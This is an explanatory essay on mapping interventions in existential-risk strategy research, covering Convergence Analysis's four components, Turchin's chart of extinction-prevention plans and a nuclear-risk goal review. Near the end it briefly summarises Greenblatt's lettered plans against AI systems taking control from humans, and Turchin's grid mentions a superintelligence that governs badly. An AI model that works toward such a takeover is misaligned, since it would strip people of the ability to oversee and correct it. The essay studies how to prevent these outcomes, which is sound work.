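# Mapping interventions before choosing them: a method of strategy research and its use on existential risk

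## What it means to map interventions before choosing among them

Mapping is the planning step in which researchers identify and sort their possible actions, and the consequences those actions could have, before judging which action is best. It has particularly interested people who study existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Such a loss could come from an engineered pandemic that killed everyone, or from a worldwide tyranny that left people alive but could never be overthrown.

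*Four components of strategy research* (MichaelA, JustinShovelain and colleagues, 2020) divides planning against existential risks into mapping the space of options, constructing strategies, modelling causality and prioritising. Michael Aird, who posts as MichaelA, and his colleagues wrote it for Convergence Analysis, an organisation that researches strategies for reducing these risks.

An intervention is a specific action that someone could take towards a goal, such as funding doctorates in biosecurity, the field that tries to prevent harm from dangerous organisms. An intermediate goal is broader. MichaelA and MaxRa (2023), in *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, placed it between a particular intervention and a high-level goal, such as reducing existential risk from AI accidents. Their examples, taken from global health, were developing better or cheaper malaria vaccines and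 improving literacy in sub-Saharan Africa. Neither goal specifies an action, but each is narrow enough that a planner can usually tell whether an action serves it.

A strategy is a set of interventions combined, coordinated and ordered to reach a high-level goal. One small strategy would be to hire senior scientists, fund doctoral students to work under them, and then introduce the whole group to the officials who write laboratory rules. The terms "strategy" and "intervention" are relative, since every intervention breaks down into smaller steps. Recruiting AI safety researchers, for example, looks like a single intervention, but it involves smaller choices, such as whether to email people or meet them in person.

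### Between values and tactics

In an earlier article for Convergence, Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson defined strategy research as "high-level research on how to best achieve a high-level goal" and placed it between values research and tactics research. Values research, which is roughly ethics, is about what people should value, and it yields a goal. That goal might be minimising existential risk for someone who gives great weight to the far future, or minimising the suffering of farm animals for someone who cares most about beings alive now, animals included. Strategy research starts from a settled goal and is about how to reach it, for instance how to divide money and effort among several existential risks according to how large each one is and how soon it could strike. Tactics research is about how to carry out one piece of the resulting plan. If the plan includes easing the competition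 to build human-level AI, a tactical question is how to foster trust between the US and Chinese governments on AI development.

There is no sharp boundary between strategy and tactics, and the same organisation can research both. GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, does strategy research in this sense when it chooses which kinds of programme to favour, and tactics research when it evaluates a single charity.

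People who skip the middle level still act on a plan, as Rozendal and colleagues point out, but the plan is implicit. Their example is the assumption that when something seems important, one should try to persuade influential people of it. In a young field, such assumptions have received little thought or feedback, and acting on them can do harm. Facts are also harder to use without a strategy. Someone who doesn't know which developments raise which risks will struggle to see why a better method for writing genes matters.

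Rozendal and colleagues model the cumulative value of research at each level as an S-shaped curve, so they do not claim that strategy research always deserves the most effort. Progress is slow at first, because the level above is still unsettled and the questions are hard to separate. It speeds up as each answer suggests new questions. It slows again once researchers have answered the big questions or found them intractable, and by then an extra hour does more good one level down. They offer no measurements for this curve, so it is best used to ask what stage a field has reached.

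To argue that existential risk research was at the strategy level, they listed what a field with full "strategic clarity" would know: the relevant actors, the available actions, how the future might develop from those actions, which sequences of actions are good, how to rank plans, and that it had missed no important consideration. They judged that the field had only a basic grasp of each. Most of that list, but not the last item, reappears in the four components of January 2020. The last item is difficult because adding to a list cannot prove that it is complete.

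### The four components

Mapping begins when one has a goal but almost no idea how to achieve it. MichaelA and colleagues suggest starting with questions such as how people could combat existential risk, how their efforts could backfire, and which factors raise the risk. The map therefore includes possible consequences as well as interventions.

Constructing strategies comes next, and here the model departs from the habit of scoring a list item by item. The post advises against simply picking an intervention from the map, and even against spending much effort on modelling or ranking interventions singly. A community will use several interventions at once, their effects will interact, and some sequences will work better than others. The planner therefore asks which interventions support each other, which get in each other's way, and whether to run them one at a time, in parallel or with some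 overlap. (How much a combination can gain over its parts is a matter of arithmetic with its own complications.)

The planner builds a causal model only at this point. The model describes, in words, a diagram or numbers, how each package of actions leads to outcomes. As a quantitative example, the post cites ALLFED's model of a package of interventions on alternative foods. ALLFED is an organisation that studies how to feed people through a global famine, such as one caused by a nuclear winter. To build the model, the planner asks what this kind of strategy has done in the past and what similar strategies have done. There is no record of averted extinctions, so a planner working on extinction has to reason from smaller disasters or from other fields.

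The last component, prioritising, means ranking the strategies by expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. A planner may calculate this or only estimate it in words. MichaelA and colleagues think the ranking matters a great deal because the best strategies are probably far better than typical ones, a pattern they also see in the success of startups and the output of researchers.

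The literature review *Advanced AI governance* divides work on AI policy in a similar way. It puts research that clarifies problems first, then research that identifies options (who the key actors are and what levers they hold), and then research that recommends priorities.

### Finding options: a small biosecurity list

The post gives five questions for the mapping stage. Two of them start a list of interventions that people in the field already use or plan to use, and interventions from similar fields that might help. The other three extend the list to options between the known ones (hybrids or compromises), options beyond them (which exaggerate some part of a known intervention), and options perpendicular to them (which do something entirely different).

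The post uses a list of three biosecurity interventions to explain why combinations matter, but it does not apply these questions to an example. The table takes that list as a starting point. Its first row comes from the post, and the other rows are illustrations.

| Question | Entries on the list |
|---|---|
| What are people already doing? | Fund biosecurity doctorates; recruit senior researchers; connect biosecurity experts with policymakers |
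| What do similar fields do? | Set up confidential reporting of near-accidents in laboratories, as aviation has for flights |
| What lies between known options? | Place doctoral students in a health ministry for a year, which joins training to policy contact |
| What lies beyond them? | Found an institute and move whole research teams into it, where the old plan recruited one scientist at a time |
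| What lies perpendicular to them? | Fit public buildings with equipment that removes viruses from the air |

The three original entries all act on experts, by training them, hiring them or introducing them to somebody. The hybrid and the exaggerated version do too. Only the borrowed idea and the perpendicular one take a different approach, which is a reasonable result from five questions. The air-cleaning equipment, for instance, would work even if no expert were paying attention.

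The spatial words are slightly misleading, though, because interventions have no agreed axes. What counts as perpendicular depends on which feature of the existing list the planner happens to notice. Someone who saw the three original entries mainly as things that funders pay for might turn to legal liability for careless laboratories and never think of ventilation. The questions help a planner think beyond the starting list, but where the planner looks next still depends on that list.

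The same five questions apply to consequences. MichaelA and colleagues mention that overly dramatic or simplistic outreach to national security officials could make them less likely to take later outreach seriously. Their point can be extended to the doctorates, since a programme that trains more biologists to handle pathogens also enlarges the group of people able to misuse one. A planner who listed only interventions would not have that consequence written down when ranking them.

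Once the planner has listed the interventions, they can begin to combine them. The post says that the order of its three interventions matters but doesn't specify one. A plausible order starts with the senior researchers, since students need supervisors, and leaves the policymakers until the group has findings worth showing them. If a rule is about to go through parliament, the opposite order may be better.

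### Why mapping comes first

The argument for mapping first is mostly logical, since people can't combine, model or rank options they haven't noticed. MichaelA and colleagues ask the reader to imagine designing strategies against existential risk without having noticed that outreach to security officials is possible, that clumsy outreach can backfire, or that misaligned AI (AI whose aims diverge from those of the people it is meant to serve) is a risk factor.

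Their remark that the best strategies are far better than typical ones gives a second reason, although they use it only to defend prioritising. Suppose, for illustration, that the values of possible strategies follow a Pareto distribution with exponent 2, in which the least valuable strategy is worth 1 and the average one is worth 2. The best of ten strategies drawn at random then has an expected value of about 5.7, and the best of twenty about 8.0. For longer lists, this value grows roughly with the square root of the list's length, so doubling the list makes its best member about 40% better. A more unequal distribution would make the gain larger. This calculation assumes that the planner can recognise the best strategy on the list, and that the second ten ideas are as good on average as the first ten. Neither assumption is safe, but it is clear enough that a short list sacrifices more value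 when the options are more unequal.

The authors call the components stages only "to some extent". They expect researchers to jump back and forth between them, and suggest that some people might specialise in one. This is sensible, because work on a later component often corrects an earlier one. For example, a modeller who traces what the doctorate programme leads to may be the first person to notice the danger of misuse, which then belongs on the map. The article by Rozendal and colleagues allows for similar movement between levels: some tactical work can inform strategic questions, and lessons from lower levels can raise new questions at higher ones.

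The main reason to cut the process short is lack of time. Rozendal and colleagues accept that the more strongly someone believes an existentially risky event, such as the arrival of human-level AI, is near, the stronger the case for acting on the current best guess. They were very uncertain about timing and reluctant to act as if little time remained, because hurried moves, such as raising the alarm without nuance, often seemed to them harmful in the long run. They also accept that other people's hard-to-reverse actions, such as a premature national AI policy, can force a response before the analysis is ready.

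Mapping also has dangers. Searching for threats to humanity may uncover new ones, and publishing them may give ideas to malicious or careless people. Rozendal and colleagues list this among the harms that strategy research can do, along with confusing the people it should inform and wasting money. On LessWrong, a discussion site where they also posted the article, one commenter argued that public strategy research probably does net harm, because good research reveals dangerous information and bad research spreads confusion. Someone replied with examples of published strategy research that had been useful, including Eric Drexler's work on the form that advanced AI might take. The critic answered that a private process can produce public results. A middle option is to publish most of a map and hold back some entries.

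### Objections and replies

A commenter named Unordinary Least Squares found the four components "fairly intuitive" and asked what was new. Aird, speaking for himself, replied that good models often seem intuitive because they make explicit what people already half know. He compared this to economics, where the statement that people buy more of a thing when it is cheaper sounds trivial but, once written down, helps uncover surprising results. He conceded that the model might add nothing if everyone already clearly recognised all the pieces and how they interact. Most readers will accept that identifying options comes before choosing among them, but the instruction to build combinations before modelling or ranking single interventions is less obvious, and anyone who scores interventions one at a time has not followed it.

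EdoArad, another commenter, welcomed the attempt to specify a method but suspected that modelling causality would be the hard part. Aird agreed that it might be the hardest step, but said that mapping is harder than it seems. It is quite easy to map part of a space, then overestimate how much of it one has covered and underestimate the odds of having missed whole clusters of important interventions or consequences. He added that this is a large part of why modelling goes wrong. A modeller can handle everything in the model carefully and still get the wrong answer because of something they never thought to include. He expected prioritising to be the simplest step, and he thought that an adequate job of constructing strategies would not fall very far short of the best one.

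Aird connected this to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of crucial considerations. *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy* (Bostrom, 2014) explained that a crucial consideration would overturn our conclusions about where to direct our efforts, while an ordinary one would only adjust them. Bostrom pictured a hiker with a map and compass who is working out the exact bearing and how much water to pour away to lighten the load. The hiker then notices that the magnet in the compass has come loose, which makes all this careful fine-tuning worthless.

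Such discoveries can come one after another and point in opposite directions, a pattern that Bostrom calls a deliberation ladder. His example is whether to fund nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. It promises better medicine and cleaner energy, which is a reason to fund it, but it could also yield new weapons of mass destruction, which is a reason not to. Somebody will develop it anyway, and it would be better if responsible people did, which favors funding it again. But the responsible people are already ahead, and extra money would only leave less time to prepare for the dangers. The argument reverses several more times, and Bostrom never finds a reason to think that he has reached the top of the ladder.

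Even a long list of interventions is therefore weak protection if one unlisted consequence can change whether many of them help or harm. Aird thought that some of the biggest successes of effective altruism, the movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, had come from mapping, and perhaps more from mapping consequences than interventions. His examples were the welfare of people millions of years from now, the safety of AI, famine after a nuclear war or an asteroid impact, and the suffering of wild animals. He said that other people had noticed each of these earlier, but the vast majority had ignored them. His list includes only considerations that somebody found, so it doesn't show how many remain. The nearest thing to a measurement comes from psychology experiments that test how many options people overlook.

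Bostrom's talk also covers how to choose intermediate goals. He wanted "signposts", quantities that a planner can try to raise or lower. People should be able to tell whether an action moves the quantity, and they should have good reason to believe that more of it is better (or worse). "Maximise expected value" fails the first test because it doesn't bring a planner any closer to a decision. "Maximise the number of people in this room" easily passes the first test but fails the second. The familiar aim of faster economic growth also fails the second, since Bostrom found it very difficult to say whether it would raise or lower existential risk. He advised anyone who suspects that crucial considerations remain undiscovered to avoid irrevocable steps, invest in more analysis, and shift their estimates less than each new argument seems to warrant.

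A commenter named Max raised the most serious challenge on the Effective Altruism Forum, under the copy of the article by Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson. Max thought that strategy research can make little further progress without drawing on tactics or data, and that effective altruists had mostly exhausted this kind of research on existential risk. He thought many crucial considerations probably remain undiscovered, but doubted that such research could find them. His reason was that he could name fewer valuable results from the previous five years than he would have expected, given the resources already spent at places such as Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. He preferred specific factual projects, such as interviewing US government officials about their understanding of AI. He said he held this view weakly and that people he respected disagreed with it.

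In his reply, David Kristoffersson agreed that strategy research with no tactics or data cannot be useful, but he believed that valuable work was possible with less of both than Max wanted. He added that deciding which tactics and data to gather is itself a strategic question, and that the whole cluster of ideas about existential risk had come out of something he would call research. Siebe Rozendal said that the three levels had looked like a one-way sequence only for the sake of clarity. He also said that plenty of strategic questions remained, especially ones that make unattractive academic papers, such as which actions and institutions are needed to reduce existential risk. Max had suggested that useful strategic thinking looks more like executives debating in a meeting than like research. Rozendal answered that companies can use their profits as feedback, but organisations working on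 existential risk don't have such clear feedback.

The lack of feedback is a reason to think harder before acting, but it also makes it difficult to tell whether the thinking was any good. A commenter on LessWrong raised a related worry, asking why strategy research should be expected to be useful when people have little ability to predict anything in most of the areas where existential risk arises. Convergence replied that better prediction requires such research. That is true of some of this research, but the reply assumes that the research will work.

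According to a footnote in the article, Allan Dafoe, then director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, disagreed more mildly. He thought that people were too uncertain about the core problems to look for the single most valuable one, and he advised newcomers to get a feel for the research landscape instead. Asked how this differed from the article's own advice, a LessWrong commenter suggested that Dafoe would have people look for anything of value without first trying to structure the whole space. On this reading, they would learn sooner whether they were good at the work, and their starting point would hardly matter where much remains undiscovered.

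Max said Convergence could prove him wrong by producing valuable strategy research within the next few years. Convergence hoped to do so but warned that foundational work can take time to produce results. Aird wrote a collection of "crucial questions for longtermists" for Convergence, partly as a research agenda. It maps questions about strategy, whereas other lists map interventions. In 2023 MichaelA and MaxRa still described limited strategic clarity as a key bottleneck for the part of AI governance concerned with the long-term future. Supporters of strategy research can take this as proof that much remains to be done, though sceptics can take it as a sign that three more years had not changed much.

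## Turchin's chart of plans to prevent human extinction

Alexey Turchin, who writes about existential risk and life extension, has tried to fit every known way of preventing human extinction onto one chart. He posted a version on LessWrong in 2015 and revised it over the next few years. *Approaches to the Prevention of Global Catastrophic Risks* (Turchin, 2018) condensed the chart into a grid and discussed how to choose a path through it. He complained that researchers had longer lists of risks than of remedies, and that the remedies were not organized, which made it hard to pick the right ones or carry them out in the right order.

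### Paying for missing ideas

For the 2015 version of the chart, Turchin (*Roadmap*, 2015) offered 50 dollars to anyone who could suggest a way of preventing extinction that it lacked. The idea had to be new, rational and consistent with modern science, and Turchin had to endorse it. He set aside 500 dollars for the prizes.

Turchin told a commenter that his main aim was to escape availability bias, the tendency to judge by the examples that come to mind easily. Someone who has just watched a film about an asteroid may think of deflecting asteroids and forget about grain stores. A list of everything people have proposed helps because the planner no longer has to rely on memory. The commenter also worried that more risks and plans remain unknown than known. A list of known ideas can't help with the unknown ones. The commenter wanted to start from the common ways systems go wrong, such as escalation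 or fixes that fail, and Turchin replied that these were the first suggestions to imply a chart with completely different principles. He awarded the commenter two prizes but kept his own principles, because he couldn't see how to repair such systems without controlling most of the world, and the chart already had a plan for such control.

The prizes rewarded both small and large contributions. Turchin paid for replacing the word "robust" with "resilient", and for the idea of obstructing dangerous research with paperwork, which appears as "piles of bureaucracy" in a later version of the chart, *All Possible Ways to Prevent Human Extinction Risks* (Turchin, 2017). One commenter proposed executing anyone who causes a global catastrophe, along with their family, and Turchin adapted this into a milder idea, an international law against raising existential risk. He rejected time travel as too fantastic.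 Another commenter won a prize for suggesting better translation between languages, then offered to return it after realising that a single global culture might leave humanity with no alternative if that culture failed.

The crowd's largest contribution was a whole block of the chart, on decentralised monitoring. Turchin's plan for preventing catastrophe had relied on control from above until a commenter asked whether risk control could work without a central power, as bitcoin works without a central bank. Local police could watch for terrorists, local health authorities could stop outbreaks, and scientists could monitor their colleagues. By 2018 Turchin had evaluated around 100 ideas, 21 of them crowdsourced on LessWrong and other social networks, and most of the public's ideas were in this block.

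One commenter in the 2015 thread admitted to posting suggestions without first reading the whole chart. The commenter had looked up global catastrophic risk on Wikipedia, thought about how to solve each problem, and only then checked the chart, which didn't include the first several solutions. The commenter suspected that other people's answers stayed close to what was already on the chart, and doubted that Turchin was getting great improvements by posing the problem this way.

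This is only one person's account, and "missing" is a loose term, because Turchin often answered a suggestion by pointing to a broader entry that covered it. For example, he treated "develop defences before the weapons exist" as a restatement of Bostrom's proposal to speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. But the account fits the weakness of the five mapping questions in the biosecurity example, where the starting list shaped the search for additions. Collecting people's ideas before showing them the list would be an easy precaution.

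Turchin also judged whether contest entries were novel and paid the prizes himself. He spent twice the prize fund, using money he had earned by selling art. He admitted that as the chart's author he wanted it to be as inclusive as possible, but that as the owner of the fund he felt stingier.

### The grid of plans and stages

The rows of the 2018 grid follow the "Plan A, Plan B" model, which Turchin took partly from nuclear safety engineering. Plan A is to prevent the catastrophe, Plan B is to survive it, and Plan C is to leave records about humanity, which a later civilisation on Earth might use to revive people. These three resemble the common division of safety measures into prevention, response and resilience. Plan D covers improbable ideas, and a final group contains "bad plans", which Turchin expects to cause a catastrophe.

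Turchin puts the plan closest to the root of the problem first, because people who try it still have the others to fall back on. For global warming, Plan A is to cut carbon emissions, Plan B is to remove carbon from the air, and Plan C is to dim sunlight with aerosols. He recommends preparing all the plans at the same time but carrying them out one after another.

The columns are stages in time: research, preparation, implementation with present technology ("low-level"), and implementation with future technology ("high-level"). In the text, Turchin describes a fifth step, "indestructibility", at which the probability of a global catastrophe is almost zero. The table gives five of the grid's eleven rows, slightly reworded.

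| Row | Research | Preparation | Low-level implementation | High-level implementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International cooperation (Plan A) | Model the risks | Win social support | A "super UN" | High-tech shields |
| World government (Plan A) | (empty) | (empty) | A war to unify the planet | Global surveillance |
| Refuges (Plan B) | Bunkers | Military submarines | Submarines designed as arks | Refuges that use nanotechnology |
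| Improbable ideas (Plan D) | Messages to aliens | (empty) | (empty) | (empty) |
| Bad ideas | Depopulation | Controlled regression | Hope, or ignore the risk | End research on existential risk |

The row for international cooperation reads as a plan in which each step makes the next possible. Researchers model the risks, and campaigners use the results to win support through lobbying, education and street protest (examples from the 2017 chart). Governments then set up a stronger United Nations, with international law on existential risk and an agency for each major danger. Much later, that body runs the shields, including asteroid defences and a worldwide "immune system" against engineered diseases.

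The row for refuges is ordered differently, with more ambitious refuges further to the right. Its entries, such as bunkers and military submarines, are kinds of refuge rather than stages of research or preparation. Turchin and his co-author Green had studied submarines separately and identified eight stages, with costs from one million to 100 billion dollars and 5 to 30 years of preparation. The chart loses that sequence because submarines share the row's four cells with bunkers and nanotechnology.

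The four cells in the row of bad ideas hold four separate ideas, so the columns have no meaning there. Depopulation, for example, is not the research stage of anything to its right.

### What a reader can and cannot see in it

The grid is most useful for deciding what to do first and what to fall back on. Nearly every plan has a version that someone could start with present technology. Turchin gives good reasons to value these early versions. They cost less, so they are more likely to happen and take less money from other projects, and they start sooner, so they protect people for longer. But new risks and technologies can make them obsolete. A planner can also read down the grid to see which plans remain if a row fails, which matters because some plans allow only one attempt. For example, a superintelligent AI that governed the world badly would prevent anyone from building a replacement.

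Empty cells are harder to interpret. In a companion chart of dangers, *A map typology of human extinction risks* (Turchin, 2015), Turchin sorted about 100 risks by mechanism and historical period, and compared the result to the periodic table, hoping it would help predict new risks. Gaps in the periodic table were informative because the elements follow a regular pattern. Plans against extinction don't, so a blank may mean that nobody has had an idea, that the stage is unnecessary, or that Turchin didn't want to fill it in. Any of these could explain the blanks before the war of unification, but the blanks could at least prompt someone to study how a world government might form without a war, or how to keep it from becoming a tyranny.

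The grid does not show conflicts between plans. For example, giving up advanced technology would rule out colonising space, but the grid does not link the two. Turchin discusses the most serious conflict in the text. Most plans are compatible at first, but the later stages of Plan A raise the question of who holds power over the whole Earth. It might be a super UN, an AI, an alliance of strong nations, one country, a team of hackers, or a decentralised network of citizens. He considers this question a major global risk in itself, since the contenders could start a world war over it. The danger is greatest in the right-hand columns, where the grid shows only achievements.

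The variants of Plan A are also more alike than they look. Turchin writes that they all lead to almost the same result, a global control system that relies on AI and surveillance. They differ mainly in who or what runs it. Anyone who objects to worldwide surveillance as such will find few options in the upper part of the grid.

The chart also doesn't show which plan works against which danger. Turchin explains that international control suits weapons of mass destruction and asteroids, that a beneficial superintelligence suits dangerous AI, and that a space colony would survive an asteroid but offer little protection from an AI that can travel over communication links. In 2015 a commenter asked for risks to be matched to solutions, and Turchin agreed that this might deserve another chart.

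### The same ideas in different groups

Turchin changed the groups between versions of the chart. *Plan of Action to Prevent Human Extinction Risks* (Turchin, 2016) describes the version that came out of the 2015 contest. Its Plan A had five parts: international control, decentralised monitoring, friendly AI, resilience and space colonisation. Plan B contained only shelters and bunkers. By the 2017 chart, he had moved resilience and space colonisation to Plan B, where they stayed in the 2018 paper.

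Both arrangements are defensible. A colony on Mars doesn't stop a pandemic on Earth, so it can be classed as a way to survive one. But if "catastrophe" means the extinction of all humans, the colony is a way to prevent it. The ideas hardly changed between the versions, and the new arrangement gave people building rockets no reason to change their work.

Moving an idea into or out of the bad plans is a bigger change, because the grid sorts by three different properties. It sorts ideas into Plans A to C by where they act in the chain of events leading to extinction, into Plan D by how likely they are to work, and into the bad plans by whether they do good or harm. Placing an idea in either of the last two categories therefore requires the kind of judgement that mapping is supposed to postpone. Turchin was openly unsure about some of these judgements. On the 2017 chart he wrote "bad plan?" beside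 two entries in Plan A, taking over the world and creating AI soon. In 2018 he wrote that the totalitarian version of world government might belong with the bad plans, depending on how it came about.

### Choosing from the grid

Turchin wants to judge a plan by how much it changes the total probability of global catastrophe for each dollar spent. Three quantities determine this:

- the probability that the plan works if people carry it out
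- its opportunity cost, meaning the probability that it stops other plans from working
- the probability that the plan itself causes a global catastrophe

Turchin adds moral cost (the number of lives lost in carrying out the plan), time, price, side benefits such as preventing smaller disasters, and the strength of the proof that the plan is needed and works. He suggests combining these into a single probability that decision makers will adopt the plan. This is a strange way to treat moral cost, because deaths then count only if they make decision makers less likely to adopt the plan.

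The risk that a plan adds can change how it ranks against other plans. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a world government would remove 10 percentage points of risk and add 7 of its own, while a fleet of submarine refuges would remove 1 point and add none. The net reduction is 3 points for the government and 1 for the refuges, so the refuges are more cost-effective if they cost less than a third as much. Turchin generally expects prevention to be easier than survival, but he similarly allows that some forms of Plan B may be more cost-effective because they are cheap and safe.

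Turchin describes three ways to combine plans. The first is to commit fully to a single plan that seems better than all the others together, as Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, does with beneficial superintelligence. The second is for humanity to work on every plan at once, which makes sense when the plans are about equally good and independent actors fund them. The third is to choose plans that help each other. His example is Elon Musk, whose work on AI safety, solar energy and a Mars colony shared funding and technology. Turchin doubts that this combination was the best, partly because a Mars colony would be expensive and fragile and would protect against few risks.

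Turchin's own choice begins with raising awareness of global risks, in the hope of international cooperation alongside decentralised monitoring. A democratic super UN would follow, and later a limited AI that could not improve itself and would watch for dangers. For Plan B he picks submarines, remote islands and bunkers, and for Plan C engraved metal disks and frozen DNA near the Moon's poles. This is a strategy in the sense that its parts have an order. But Turchin doesn't score it on his own criteria, so a reader who prefers Musk's combination can't find the step at which they disagree.

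### Adding up the chances

The only numbers Turchin gives for the plans are estimates of their chance of success. In *Plan of Action to Prevent Human Extinction Risks*, he gave 10% each to international control, decentralised monitoring and friendly AI, 1% each to resilience, space colonisation and shelters, and 0.001% to Plans C and D. In the 2018 paper, he gave 10% to "some version of Plan A", 1% to Plan B and less than 0.01% to Plan C.

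In both sets, each figure is the probability that the plan would prevent a global catastrophe if it were the only plan carried out and catastrophe were inevitable without it. This makes the plans comparable, but the figures can't reflect one of Turchin's main criteria, the danger that a plan adds, because no plan can make a certain catastrophe more likely.

Turchin does not combine his estimates into an overall chance for humanity. Doing so requires an extra assumption, and the simplest is that the plans succeed or fail independently. The chance that all six main entries of 2016 fail is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.71, which leaves a 29% chance that at least one succeeds. The chance that both main entries of 2018 fail is 0.9 × 0.99, or about 0.89, which leaves an 11% chance that at least one succeeds.

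| Entries | Estimates | Chance that at least one works, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Two plans (2018) | 10%, 1% | 11% |
| Six plans (2016) | 10%, 10%, 10%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 29% |
| Six plans, but with friendly AI divided into two projects at 10% each | 10% four times, 1% three times | 36% |

The total fell by almost two thirds between 2016 and 2018 mostly because of the size of the categories, not because humanity's prospects worsened that much. Moving resilience and space colonisation from Plan A to Plan B has no effect on the total, because the same six numbers are multiplied. The total drops when one estimate of 10% replaces three. It rises again when someone divides a plan in two and gives each half a figure that feels right for a whole plan, as in the last row (an invented case). To keep the total constant, each half would need about 5.1%. People who estimate entries one at a time have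 no particular reason to notice that the total depends on how the plans are divided.

The 29% total assumes that the plans' chances of success are independent, which is generous. If the three large plans would all succeed in the same circumstances, for example only when the great powers are willing to cooperate, having three adds little to having one. The total for the six entries of 2016 is 10% if they overlap completely, and 33% if no two would ever succeed in the same circumstances. The 2016 post suggests a good deal of overlap, since Turchin expected international control and AI to merge in practice. If so, his two sets of estimates are consistent, and 29% is too high.

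Turchin's figures for the individual plans are rough. He called international control the most likely to succeed, because it needs no fundamentally new technology or social arrangement, but gave it the same 10% as the two plans below it. Drawing on other people's estimates, he put the risk of catastrophe this century at 50%, and he hoped that carrying out the most effective plan would cut it by a factor of ten. By his own six figures, the risk would fall only to about 35%, even if the plans were independent. In the thread on his chart of dangers, he conceded that his probabilities for the risks were "more or less arbitrary", and there is little sign that he had firmer grounds for the plans.

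### Listing harmful plans

Turchin's 2017 chart has a separate block for terrible options, which most people leave out when they draw up such lists. The block includes extreme birth control, brain implants that suppress dangerous thoughts, deliberate small catastrophes, and trusting in positive thinking. In the 2018 paper, he says he lists totalitarian world government only to show that it is a possible, though undesirable, solution.

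Listing bad plans makes the chart more complete, and it shows people who arrive at these ideas on their own that somebody has already considered and rejected them. It also reveals how close some respectable plans come to bad ones. The 2017 chart lists "relinquishment of dangerous science" as a bad plan but includes an international ban on dangerous technologies in Plan A. Using a small catastrophe to prevent a large one is a bad plan on the chart, yet a small catastrophe that unites humanity appears under Plan A's world takeover. Anyone who supports a ban has reason to ask at what point it would become relinquishment.

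The argument against including bad plans is that a place in the chart can make harmful ideas look respectable and, as Rozendal and colleagues noted, publication can spread them. Turchin tried to limit this spread in his chart of risks, *A map typology of human extinction risks*. He offered no prizes for additions, in case prizes made people too creative, and asked contributors to send dangerous ideas privately or merely to mention that they had one. A chart of plans can also contain dangerous ideas. His block of bad plans names biological weapons as a means of depopulation, though a much vaguer entry could still serve as a warning.

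Another weakness of Turchin's labels is that they come without arguments. He labels ending research on existential risk a bad plan, although one LessWrong commenter made a serious case that public strategy research does net harm. Readers can't tell from the chart what would change his verdict. *Democratising Risk*, by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, calls on scholars of existential risk to state the moral and empirical assumptions in their analyses and to make the field's judgements more democratic. Adding a sentence of explanation beside each bad plan would be a modest start.

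### A plan that nobody carries out

Turchin ends his paper with a list of shortcomings. There is no generally accepted picture of the risks, each plan carries risks of its own, and researchers in the field have many ideas but don't know which are best or how to get from the present situation to any of them. He also concedes that some ideas may not fit the grid. He still thinks having a plan is better than having none.

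The most damaging item on the list is that the plan "has no agent". The chart describes what humanity as a whole could do, but humanity is not united, so individuals and states have to find their own place in the plan. Two years earlier, Turchin had suggested that scarce resources might justify concentrating on one plan, and then asked, "But who will choose?" He expected that nobody would, and that different actors would independently cover the range of plans, each with their own idea of how to save the world. If so, their efforts would lack the coordination that makes a set of interventions a strategy.

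A foundation with ten million dollars and an interest in pandemics could find quarantine, vaccine stockpiles and bunkers on the full chart. But it couldn't tell which ones governments already fund, which need a law before money would help, or which a foundation could start next month. The grid would need another dimension or different rows to show this.

Greenblatt (2025) uses the second approach for a narrower problem, the risk that AI systems take control from humans. His plans are also lettered, but according to how much cooperation exists and who can act. Plan A assumes strong international cooperation and ten years for safety work. Under Plan B the US government secures one to three years, and under Plan C a leading AI company uses its own lead of two to nine months. Plan D is for a small team inside a company with little institutional support, and Plan E is for a world with almost no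 dedicated effort, where the main task is to build political will. His estimates of the risk of an AI takeover range from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E. A government official and an AI company employee would start from different plans, and each could tell which one applied to them.

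## Nuclear risk: sorting goals by the stage at which they act

A chart that covers every danger has little room for any one of them. In 2021 Michael Aird, by then at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, began a narrower map of the goals that people could pursue to reduce the risk from nuclear weapons. He and a collaborator, Will Aldred, planned to divide these intermediate goals into four categories:

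- reducing the odds of nuclear conflict, or of any other detonation that isn't a test
- changing how a nuclear conflict unfolds, so that it does less harm
- improving people's ability to withstand the harm or recover from it
- cross-cutting and indirect work, such as building up the field

The first three categories are in the order of a war's stages, much as Turchin's Plan A comes before his Plan B. Aird and Aldred published only the first, as a blog post in 2023.

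### Rating 28 ways to prevent a nuclear war

Within that category, Aird and Aldred separate nuclear conflicts that grow out of a conventional war, nuclear conflicts that don't, and detonations that are accidental or carried out by non-state actors. They break these down into 28 goals narrow enough to assess. For each goal, they tried to judge how much nuclear risk would change with progress, how easily extra resources would bring that progress, which resources the goal most needs, and what else might change. The table lists six of the 28 goals from the Rethink Priorities review.

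| Goal | Effect on nuclear risk | Difficulty | Resources most needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete nuclear disarmament | Major reduction | Almost impossible unless the world changes radically | Advocates with political connections; diplomats |
| Pledges never to use nuclear weapons first | Small reduction | Moderately hard | No clear front-runner |
| Other limits on when states would use them | Small reduction | Not very hard | No clear front-runner |
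| Better early-warning systems | Moderate reduction | Somewhat hard | Unsure |
| Fewer warheads on each missile | Major reduction | Moderately hard | Advocates with political connections; diplomats |
| Fewer nuclear accidents | Major reduction | Moderately hard | Advocates with political connections |

The judgement about side effects matters most for disarmament. Aird and Aldred expect a world without nuclear weapons to have more conventional wars, and perhaps more dangerous weapons of other kinds, because states would want a substitute.

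By these ratings, two of the 28 goals clearly combine a major reduction in risk with only moderate difficulty: putting fewer warheads on each missile, and reducing accidents. Both come from the later part of the list, which received even less research than the rest. The ratings there are mostly Aldred's own and especially tentative. Four of the six "major" ratings come from this part, so the goals that stand out may be the best ones, or nobody may have had time to find their obstacles.

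The resources column helps answer a question that Turchin's chart left open, which is what a foundation with money could usefully do. Funding is not the main need in any row, although in four rows all types of resource have about equal weight. In most of the other rows, the main need is for diplomats or people whom senior officials would listen to, and a foundation would have to find such people before it could pay them.

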